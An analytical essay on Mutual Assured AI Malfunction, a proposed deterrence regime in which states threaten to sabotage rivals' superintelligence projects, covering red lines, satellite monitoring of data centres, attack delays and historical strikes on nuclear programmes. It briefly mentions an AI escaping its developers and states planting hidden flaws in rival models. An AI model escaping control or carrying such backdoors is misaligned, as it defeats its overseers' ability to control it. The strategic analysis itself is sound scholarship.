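Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM might support forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, because a country that can hack its rival's project is less likely to bomb it. But a lab that Chinese intelligence can enter is probably open to other intruders too, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. A developer would have to keep criminals out while remaining vulnerable to states, which would be difficult.

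The threat of sabotage is meant to deter both countries. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt also consider the case in which Beijing is ahead and Washington has to decide how to respond. An American who thinks a Chinese strike on Virginia would be outrageous can use this case to check whether they object to sabotage itself or only to being its target.

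### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues write that "MAIM is the default" and argue that governments should preserve it. Delaney separates these two claims. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will keep any country from reaching superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the view that this would be the safest likely path, so people should try to bring it about. Someone could hold either view without the other.

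The proposal's wording has encouraged confusion about whether it advocates attacks. Hendrycks announced the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. The first version of that announcement said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", and a revision said that they threaten sabotage "for deterrence". Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. That is consistent with the theory, because a deterrent that works never has to be used, but a government that adopted the theory would still have to prepare the attacks and be willing to carry them out.

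Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, assuming that the United States leads, and gives each a rough probability:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying them gives about 25%. The first step depends on the speed of progress. If AI takes off too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it improves slowly, the United States may never get a lead large enough for China to fear. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time to react. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could misjudge reports from even excellent spies.

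Delaney's estimates also imply a 42% chance that China sabotages American AI effectively (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second figure is not a probability of war, because the Americans might think China was bluffing, or keep working in protected sites without retaliating. Still, on these estimates a failed attempt at deterrence is about two-thirds as likely as a successful one. The percentages are personal guesses, and raising each to 80% would double the chance of success to 51%, so they are more useful for seeing how the steps combine than as a forecast.

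MAIM describes the present poorly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026 by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. No government is publicly threatening to disable a rival's laboratory. Calling MAIM the "default" can therefore only be a claim about what governments would do once they took superintelligence seriously.

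Whether to adopt Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on values as well as facts. Delaney compares a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. Someone who thinks AI alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy, or who would hate to share the future with the Chinese Communist Party, will not. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

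### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side's forces can survive a first strike and then destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival has finished building the AI system it fears. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace, which was that neither side could gain by striking first.

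Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make MAD work and argue that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them. The last column below gives an assessment of how much each difference matters.

| Condition | Under MAD | Under MAIM | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | No single event marks a bid for dominance | A great deal |
| Visible threat | Sensors detect incoming missiles | Rivals can see a data centre but may not know what runs inside | A great deal |
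| Known attacker | The victim can tell who fired | Hackers can hide or imitate others | Only if the sabotage is meant as a warning |
| A surviving response | Submarines and hidden launchers survive a first strike | The means of sabotage must keep up with the rival's defences | More as AI improves |
| An effective response | Missiles are very hard to stop | The victim may rebuild or train elsewhere | A great deal |
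| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI could escape its developers | It makes sabotage both more tempting and more justified |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have accepted the theory | Less if officials learn |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A state disrupts a project that looks like an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked. The state can also remain anonymous, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back.

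Supporters of deterrence by sabotage are right about retaliation but only half right about attribution, because they also say that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival knows that it was sabotaged and by whom. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software bug, the government behind the project learns nothing about what other countries will tolerate. If it suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country, it draws a false conclusion about that country's limits.

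A country with a secure second strike can wait to find out whether a warning is real, but a country that relies on sabotage cannot wait as long, because its rival's AI may soon be good enough at defence to block the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison fits MAIM's logic better than MAD does, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

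### Where the red line would be

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Taking the unwanted action must require crossing a red line, which the deterrer must be able to monitor and communicate clearly. The deterrer must also be able and willing to respond. The response must harm the target more than the action would benefit it, and the target must care about such harms and benefits. Abecassis considers the lack of a usable red line MAIM's main defect.

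Hendrycks has proposed treating an intelligence recursion, such as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, as a red line. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. An AI that writes ordinary software may be very close to one that writes a devastating cyberweapon. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is hard because a better programming model is usually also a better AI researcher, and because developers keep adding abilities after training. Developers cannot always predict these abilities themselves, so a foreign spy is unlikely to predict them.

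Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but a threat tied to a red line works only if the state making it can already tell when a rival has crossed it. This is a real problem, but it probably doesn't defeat the plan. A state can spy without its rival's permission and could use what it finds to make a crude first threat, which might then get it better access.

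Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be a useless threshold but argue that deterrence does not need a precise one. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require only "reasonable" conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

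Vague threats can deter, but the power grid is a poor example. If an attack blacked out Chicago, everyone would know that something had happened, even if they disagreed about how to respond. Automated research has no equivalent moment. When METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, there had been no event that a foreign government could have treated as crossing a line. A lab that kept a few people to approve the AIs' decisions could truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. The objection therefore still holds. Governments might agree on a cruder sign, such as the amount of computing power in one project, but this would also restrict a good deal of harmless work.

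### Threatening a country that has nuclear weapons

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, argue that the basic threat is not credible. As Mazarr restates the argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can be deterred from carrying out the threat. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and China's leaders might rather risk American domination than such a strike.

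Missiles would be worse. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch the long-range missiles that could reach American data centres, the DF-41 and DF-5B, in a way that Washington would know to be non-nuclear. American officers would have to decide whether an incoming missile was nuclear before it landed. A Chinese government that understood this would be reluctant to fire, and the American government would know that.

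Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change when the facts do, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that once officials understand superintelligence, they will see a bid for it as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already prepare for operations against their rivals, so the lower rungs of the escalation ladder hardly need a new doctrine.

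The argument is persuasive for the lower rungs of escalation, such as hacking. The two countries already hack each other without going to war, and Fearon's comparison of nuclear disputes with auctions suggests that a government fighting for its survival could outbid one fighting for a better AI. But Hendrycks and Khoja's own example weakens their case for the higher rungs. If an American threat of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking the power grid, a similar threat could keep it from attacking data centres, some of which depend on that grid. A Chinese threat to hack an American project is therefore credible, but a threat to bomb it is credible only if Beijing is close to desperate. This seriously limits deterrence, because a well-protected project might survive any attack short of bombing.

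### False alarms

Mazarr and the other RAND critics also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would search the other's programme for signs of danger without knowing quite what those signs were. Jason Ross Arnold makes the related argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies on watching a rival's progress and that this is harder than its proponents admit.

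Even a small error rate adds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 1% chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the threshold for sabotage. Over five years, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 70% (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). In a MAIM regime, the first response to a false alarm should be a cyberattack rather than a missile strike. But the victim would know it had done nothing to provoke the attack, and might conclude that its rival was trying to get ahead.

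Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Agreed thresholds and inspections would at least give governments a way to respond before they panicked.

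This reply rebuts the claim that rejecting MAIM would make the fear go away. It is a weaker defence of adopting MAIM, because a doctrine creates its own hazards. Officials have to write plans, place software in the other side's networks and practise making the decision quickly. A country that finds such software cannot easily tell whether it is meant for deterrence or for an imminent attack. The measures that would reassure both sides, especially inspections, also need the most cooperation and would probably come last.

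Some evidence suggests that fear alone is less likely to trigger preemption than the critics suppose. Alnajar's review of a book edited by the historian Hal Brands quotes Jacquelyn Schneider's finding, from experiments and war games, that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". This should lower the estimated risk of a first strike driven by fear, but raise concern about how the target of sabotage would respond, since a country that has just lost a training run to foreign hackers is likely to be angry.

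### Racing to finish before the attack

A leading country could respond to the threat of sabotage by speeding up. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack. Rehman and colleagues add that giving in is about as bad as being attacked, because the country loses its programme either way. It therefore has little to lose by continuing and hoping to succeed.

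Whether the threat of sabotage deters a country depends partly on what the country gets if it gives in. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that gets it, the project costs 1, and sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. Racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 1. If a country that gives in gets nothing, it will race unless sabotage is more than 99% likely to work, which nobody can guarantee. If it can still develop ordinary AI, trusts its rival to hold back as well, and values this outcome at 30, any probability above 69% is enough to deter it.

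Rehman and colleagues are therefore right if complying means shutting down, but much less so if it means giving up only the most dangerous kind of research. Hendrycks and Khoja want to aim the threat at risky methods such as a recursion, which would push developers towards safer ones. They argue that even a state bent on racing would have to divert money and time from research to defences. If it ignored every warning and kept fortifying its laboratories, it would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not say what these steps are, but few options other than force would remain once sabotage had failed.

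The objection about timing is harder to answer. If the threat expires when the leader succeeds, a rival must carry it out before then, when the evidence is weaker. The leader knows this and has a reason to hide its progress or rush the final stage. Inspection would help, but a government planning to break out would have strong reason to refuse or delay it. The objection therefore stands, and it is stronger the faster the final stage can be completed.

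### Delay as the likely result

Even successful sabotage would probably not end a project. Wildeford and Delaney expect the victim to rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Abecassis notes that developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they might notice tampering and restore an earlier saved copy. In exercises Abecassis has seen, the two countries sabotage each other and both continue more slowly.

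Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. If denial is weak, governments have to add punishment. In the example above, racing was worth 39 even with a 60% chance that sabotage would stop the project, while giving in was worth 30. To deter the race, the saboteur would also have to threaten at least 15 in extra damage whenever the sabotage succeeded (0.6 × 15 = 9). If giving in was worth nothing, the extra damage would have to be 65. Abecassis thinks a serious threat would therefore have to include attacks beyond the AI project, which is the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

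Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will hold off a destabilising project for some years, until governments can move to a system with better verification. Delay is valuable for that purpose. The United States leads by perhaps four to eight months, so sabotage that delayed it by six months could erase most of the lead. Delaney suggests a way to weaken a rival that takes fewer resources, which is to plant hidden flaws in its models or merely claim to have done so. Generals may then not want the models near weapons, because they cannot be sure whom the models will obey.

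Sabotage that delayed a project by six months would have to be repeated, and the victim would learn from each attack. The victim would probably also sabotage the attacker in return, in which case both would lose time and the gap between them might not change. The delay could still improve safety if researchers used it to work out how to control advanced AI systems, but it would do little to change the balance of power, which MAIM's proponents expect governments to care about most.

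Sabotaging data centres cannot stop algorithms from improving. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner projected, a result that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this makes it implausible that deterrence could halt AI permanently. Eventually, the project a rival fears would no longer need a data centre large enough for the rival to find.

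### When the risk might be worth taking

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the three philosophers who wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, neither endorse nor reject MAIM. They think deterrence would be most worth considering if there were strong evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close, and if little else could be done about it. Deterrence could buy time for technical research and agreements, and it could prevent a race.

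Deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may weaken as conditions change. Frontier projects may use their own AI to find and repair security flaws until hacking no longer works. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, and a government might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced model was inside. MAIM also works only if the important decision-makers already accept its reasoning. A leader who does not think superintelligence is possible will not understand why a rival is alarmed by a large training run, and may mistake the first act of sabotage for unprovoked aggression.

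Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see risks for alignment in both a deterrence regime and an open race. More time would help researchers, but governments in a standoff would want AI systems that are good at outmanoeuvring an enemy, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power. They cannot say which option carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and nobody else has shown which does. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is safer than an uncontrolled race, but they compare a race with few safeguards to a standoff in which governments have adopted most of their recommendations.

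Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's condition is sensible but hard to apply. Strong evidence that superintelligence is close may appear only months before it arrives, whereas governments would need years to agree on thresholds, move data centres and set up inspections. If they wait for the evidence, they will be threatening sabotage without the measures that make such threats tolerable.

Abecassis would solve this by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor and block, and a government would have more time to act. Mazarr would replace the threats with mutual restraint and resilience. An earlier line would fix MAIM's worst defect, but it would also forbid much of the ordinary AI that both countries want. Each country would then gain less by complying, so the threat needed to enforce the line would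 have to be correspondingly more severe.

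## Whether a rival's AI project can be watched and stopped

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to find the project's buildings, which is the easiest part, then judge how far the project has got and do lasting damage.

### What an outsider can see

A large AI data centre is hard to hide from satellites because it needs rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. An analyst can estimate how much power the site can use by counting the cooling units. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method on a site in Inner Mongolia, where builders began clearing land in October 2023. In a June 2025 satellite image, the cooling fans on one building appeared as coloured smears, a sign that they were moving, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was running. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers, but it was probably not fully in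 use, because there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By August three buildings were operating, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents between them. Epoch AI is a small research group that relied on commercial images, company disclosures and chip data, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

Satellites also help expose bluffing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Khazna, which is building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed parts of the foundations were still missing.

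Satellites cannot show the equipment inside a data centre. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, estimates of power based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts (MW), while the published figure was 300. Even an exact power figure leaves the amount of compute uncertain. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the world's largest AI data centre, uses about 0.85. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could be off by a factor of 2.5. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

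According to the same study, satellites are better at following construction than at finding data centres, because many data centres look like other large buildings. Epoch AI's researchers look for sites in announcements, news reports and social media before checking the images, and a secret project would not be announced.

Power use can reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, enough to stand out on many power grids. But some aircraft carriers have reactors of that size, so a state could power a hidden site without using the grid. Monitoring the grid also requires help from the electricity company, which a rival's company would not give. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW, and 10,000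 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 MW. Electricity measurements may not clearly distinguish the smaller ones from hospitals or cold-storage warehouses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that outsiders would struggle to find an underwater data centre, or one whose operators were good at keeping secrets.

Chip sales are another clue, but smuggling makes them unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total. Public allegations account for fewer than 300,000 of these. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Reporters in China have found dozens of small dealers, some selling a few hundred chips at a time. Washington may therefore know roughly how many chips were smuggled without knowing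 which buildings they are in.

Spies and whistleblowers can reveal what a lab is doing as well as where it is. They matter more for AI than they did for earlier weapons programmes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that leave a notable physical trace, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

### Progress that leaves no trace

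Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on rivals noticing a bid for dominance in time, and Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers explains why they might not. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter just as much. Breakthroughs can also come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret them, and the work is spread over many labs and sites. He adds that spying can raise tensions, since an agent who gets into a lab to check its progress can also steal its secrets.

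Arnold's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for much less than American frontier models cost, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek's progress by counting its chips would have underestimated it. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

False alarms could be common even if analysts were good at their jobs. Suppose 500 data centres are large enough to matter, five of them are training a dangerous model, and analysts classify each site correctly 95% of the time. They would flag about five sites correctly and 25 wrongly, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Better evidence about each site would reduce the number of false alarms, but most of it would have to come from inside.

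Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race, but this does not make the projects easier to see. Their point about lax security at most labs is a better answer to Arnold, because a spy who can read a lab's internal messages does not need to infer its algorithms from visible features such as the size of a cooling tower.

China is better placed to watch American AI projects than the United States is to watch Chinese ones. Arnold thinks American labs are easier to infiltrate than Chinese labs, which have close ties to the state and operate in a country with few limits on domestic surveillance. American analysts can study the open-weight models that Chinese labs publish, but they see only what a lab has chosen to release. China might therefore have warning of an American breakthrough, while a Chinese one would be more likely to surprise the United States.

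But American secrecy is increasing. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have tightened security around their most capable models. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

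The companies made the discoveries "in recent months", while the government first referred to them publicly on 2 December. In between, two companies and one government knew about a strategically valuable ability that the public did not. The data centre would have looked the same from above on the day a model found the weaknesses. Chinese spies may have known, but a government without them would have learned only when Washington chose to reveal it. Even then the news was confusing, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

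Keeping the methods secret makes sense because publishing them would help criminals, but a foreign government cannot verify that this is the reason. It would see the same silence if Washington were using the weaknesses to read its messages. However, two labs found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. A secret of this kind may give one country an advantage for months but be a poor basis for lasting dominance.

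### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

Epoch AI's list of AI data centres now covers 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. *AI data centers*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that the 86 sites listed in September 2026 held 44% of the world's AI compute. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

The five largest AI data centers on the list are all American. They have 28% of the list's power capacity, so they may hold about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips. Compute is slowly becoming more concentrated, because the largest site's compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while new capacity worldwide doubles every nine months.

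China's sites are harder to count. Staff at the Federal Reserve left China out of a chart of planned AI clusters because they had too little information. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and hyperscale data centres in 2023, but that figure includes sites built for ordinary computing. If smuggled chips were a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million H100-equivalents. The Horinger site has at most 4% of that. To destroy half of China's AI compute, an attacker would have to hit at least 12 sites of Horinger's size, and more if the chips were spread over smaller ones. Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad, so attacking one company's computing could mean attacking a third country.

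These numbers help to explain a disagreement about how vulnerable AI projects are. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues count hundreds of targets, too many to hit without nuclear weapons, while Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a frontier project easy to disable. Both can be right, because stopping one company's largest training run takes far fewer attacks than stopping a country's AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a strong case about the training run, but governments care about the country's research, and Mazarr's objection is hard to answer at that scale.

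Burying the data centres would protect them, but Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that it takes three to five times as long as building above ground and raises a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. The delay would be the bigger obstacle. AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a government that feared for its survival could find the money. But a normal data centre takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so by that estimate a buried one would take four and a half to twelve and a half years. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months, and if that continued, it would rise about fortyfold before even the fastest buried project opened.

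*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that developers cannot add security later, because essential infrastructure takes years to obtain. A country that started building an underground data centre now could not expect to open it before mid-2031, and its rival would probably see the digging.

Dispersal is quicker, and RAND's researchers see it as stabilising. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Training is hard to disperse because thousands of chips process different batches of data and repeatedly combine their results to update the model. Sending those results over long distances is slow, and combining them less often can make the training less effective. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, relays a claim that a Chinese network spanning 40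 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure deserves little weight until someone trains a frontier model on such a network. But much AI research consists of separate, smaller experiments, which can already run in different places.

### Whether better hacking helps the saboteur or the defender

An AI that can find a flaw in software helps an attacker exploit it and a defender repair it. The 2026 evidence covers attack more than defence. In the government tests of Kimi K3 described earlier, the best American models were far better than the Chinese one at exploiting browser flaws. Those tests show that the leading models are dangerous and that a lag of some months can make a large difference, but not how well those models would work against an AI lab using its own best model for defence.

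The cryptography disclosure gives some idea of how long a defender might need. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the new standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. If they found the weaknesses two months before announcing them, the full repair could take about nine months. Both are among the most capable software companies in the world, and their models can do much of the repair work.

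Suppose a rival's models make the same discovery four to eight months after the leader's. By then the leader has done much of its repair work, so its systems are exposed for another one to five months. If the leader has kept the discovery secret, the rival starts repairs only when it makes the discovery itself, so its systems are exposed for 13 to 17 months. Better AI would therefore favour the country that is ahead, whether it is attacking or defending.

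The leader's advantage in AI weakens deterrence by sabotage, which is supposed to give the trailing country a way to stop the leader. A cyberattack would have to break into networks defended by a better AI than the attacker's own, and its chances would get worse as the gap grew. The trailing country might do better by bribing an engineer or tampering with a shipment of equipment, neither of which requires the best model.

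The example exaggerates the leader's advantage in one respect. The weaknesses are in widely used mathematics, so Washington could not urge American companies to replace it without also warning everyone else, and Chinese engineers could then switch to safer standards without knowing the method of attack. By contrast, American agencies could keep a flaw in one Chinese lab's own software secret without leaving American systems exposed.

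### How much time an attack would buy

No public estimate of the likely delay has much evidence behind it, since nobody has attacked a frontier AI project on this scale. A rough calculation is still possible for an attack that destroys chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Assume that a country's stock of compute would have grown at the same rate, that new chips keep arriving as planned, and that there is somewhere to put them. If the attack destroys a fraction f of the stock, then t years later the country is behind schedule by

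ln[2.5ᵗ / (2.5ᵗ − f)] / ln 2.5

years. The results, in months, are as follows.

| Share of compute destroyed | Delay right after the attack | Delay one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 9 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 6 months |

The delay shrinks because the new chips soon outnumber those lost. At its expected 2026 output, Huawei would need about five weeks to replace all the chips at Horinger. Nvidia would need a little over three weeks to replace those at Colossus 2, though other customers have already ordered most of its 2026 output.

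Buildings are harder to replace. Each one at Horinger has taken about two years to build, so a country with no spare space could be delayed that long if a site were destroyed. But there is often spare space. Companies have reportedly filled only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area.

A government could also replace lost chips by taking them from less important uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the world's total. If it had lost half of them, the US government could have replaced them with about 6% of the AI compute in the country. Taking over the machines and moving the work would have caused a delay of perhaps one to three months.

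Sabotaging a training run without damaging the hardware would probably delay a project less than destroying the hardware would. If the engineers took a month to notice the problem and another month to find the cause, they could restore a clean copy of the model and lose about two months. Sabotage that went undetected for longer would cause a longer delay, but a large company can often train several models at once, and the others might be unaffected.

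The table probably overstates the effect on AI progress, because about half of that progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers can keep improving. If losing chips did not slow that work at all, the nine-month delay would be closer to four and a half months. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the true delay should be between four and a half and nine months. A delay in that range would matter to a leader who is only four to eight months ahead, but it would not last unless the attacks continued.

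To delay a rival's AI project by years, an attacker would also have to cut off its supply of new chips. For the United States, that could mean attacking the Chinese factories that make Huawei's processors and memory. For China, it would mean halting chip production in Taiwan, which could start a much larger war than one over data centres.

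## The record of attacks on rivals' weapons programmes

Governments have often tried to stop a rival from finishing a weapon that would shift the balance of power, and the best-documented cases concern nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries that had no nuclear weapons. The first target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research. A British commando raid failed in 1942. Bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs later sank a ferry that was carrying the heavy water away.

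Other governments considered attacks but did not carry them out. Egypt considered destroying Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984.

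### What predicts an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a state without nuclear weapons. (Kreps is the political scientist who later argued that the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous.) They then used statistics to test four explanations against these cases.

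Fear of the target mattered most in decisions to attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. Past violence between the two countries is one sign of such fear. Fuhrmann adds that every attack on a non-nuclear state in the survey was against an undemocratic one, although several democracies also worked on a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war with each other.

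The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same numbers. An estimate almost three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8.

More surprisingly, the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Yet in 1994 the United States held back from bombing North Korea's reactors partly because of the likely military consequences, even though Defense Secretary William Perry later said it had been "prepared to risk a war". India's government feared condemnation if it bombed Kahuta. These cases are compatible with the overall pattern if the most frightening targets are also the ones best able to retaliate, because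 governments would then have more reason both to attack and to refrain. No target in the data had nuclear weapons, so the result cannot show that a government would disregard the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the risk of militarised conflict rises as a state gets closer to having a nuclear bomb. The commitment problem predicts this, because a rival has less time left to act. Fuhrmann's two warning signs of an attack are a history of fighting between the states and an authoritarian target. Both apply to an American decision about attacking China, which is authoritarian and fought the United States in Korea. But because both countries have nuclear weapons, the statistics are a better guide to what either might do about an AGI project in a smaller, hostile state than to what they might do about each other's.

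### The Soviet programme, 1945 to 1954

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union wanted them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread in these years. Nobody can say how many leaders supported it, because striking first went against a strong American ideal and they often advocated it only in veiled terms.

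The debate over preventive war was loudest in 1950. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely, and the Korean War had just begun. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech suggesting starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned it. The air force suspended the commander of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week.

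TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for attacking the Soviet Union. The United States would probably keep making more bombs each month than the Soviets, but its effective superiority would never be greater than it was then, because 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. With a couple of hundred, the Soviets could destroy America's industrial centres. The United States was therefore declining only in the sense that it would soon be unable to attack without suffering a devastating reply. An American government could feel the same about AI, even while its lead was still growing, if Chinese models were about to become able to cripple American infrastructure.

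American leaders never had a good moment to strike the Soviet Union. In 1947 they had 13 bombs, far too few to defeat it or stop its army from invading Western Europe. By 1950 they had about 300, but the Soviets had begun to build their own. NSC-68, a government policy paper from that spring, said that a surprise attack was unlikely to make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether waiting was wise, but by early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

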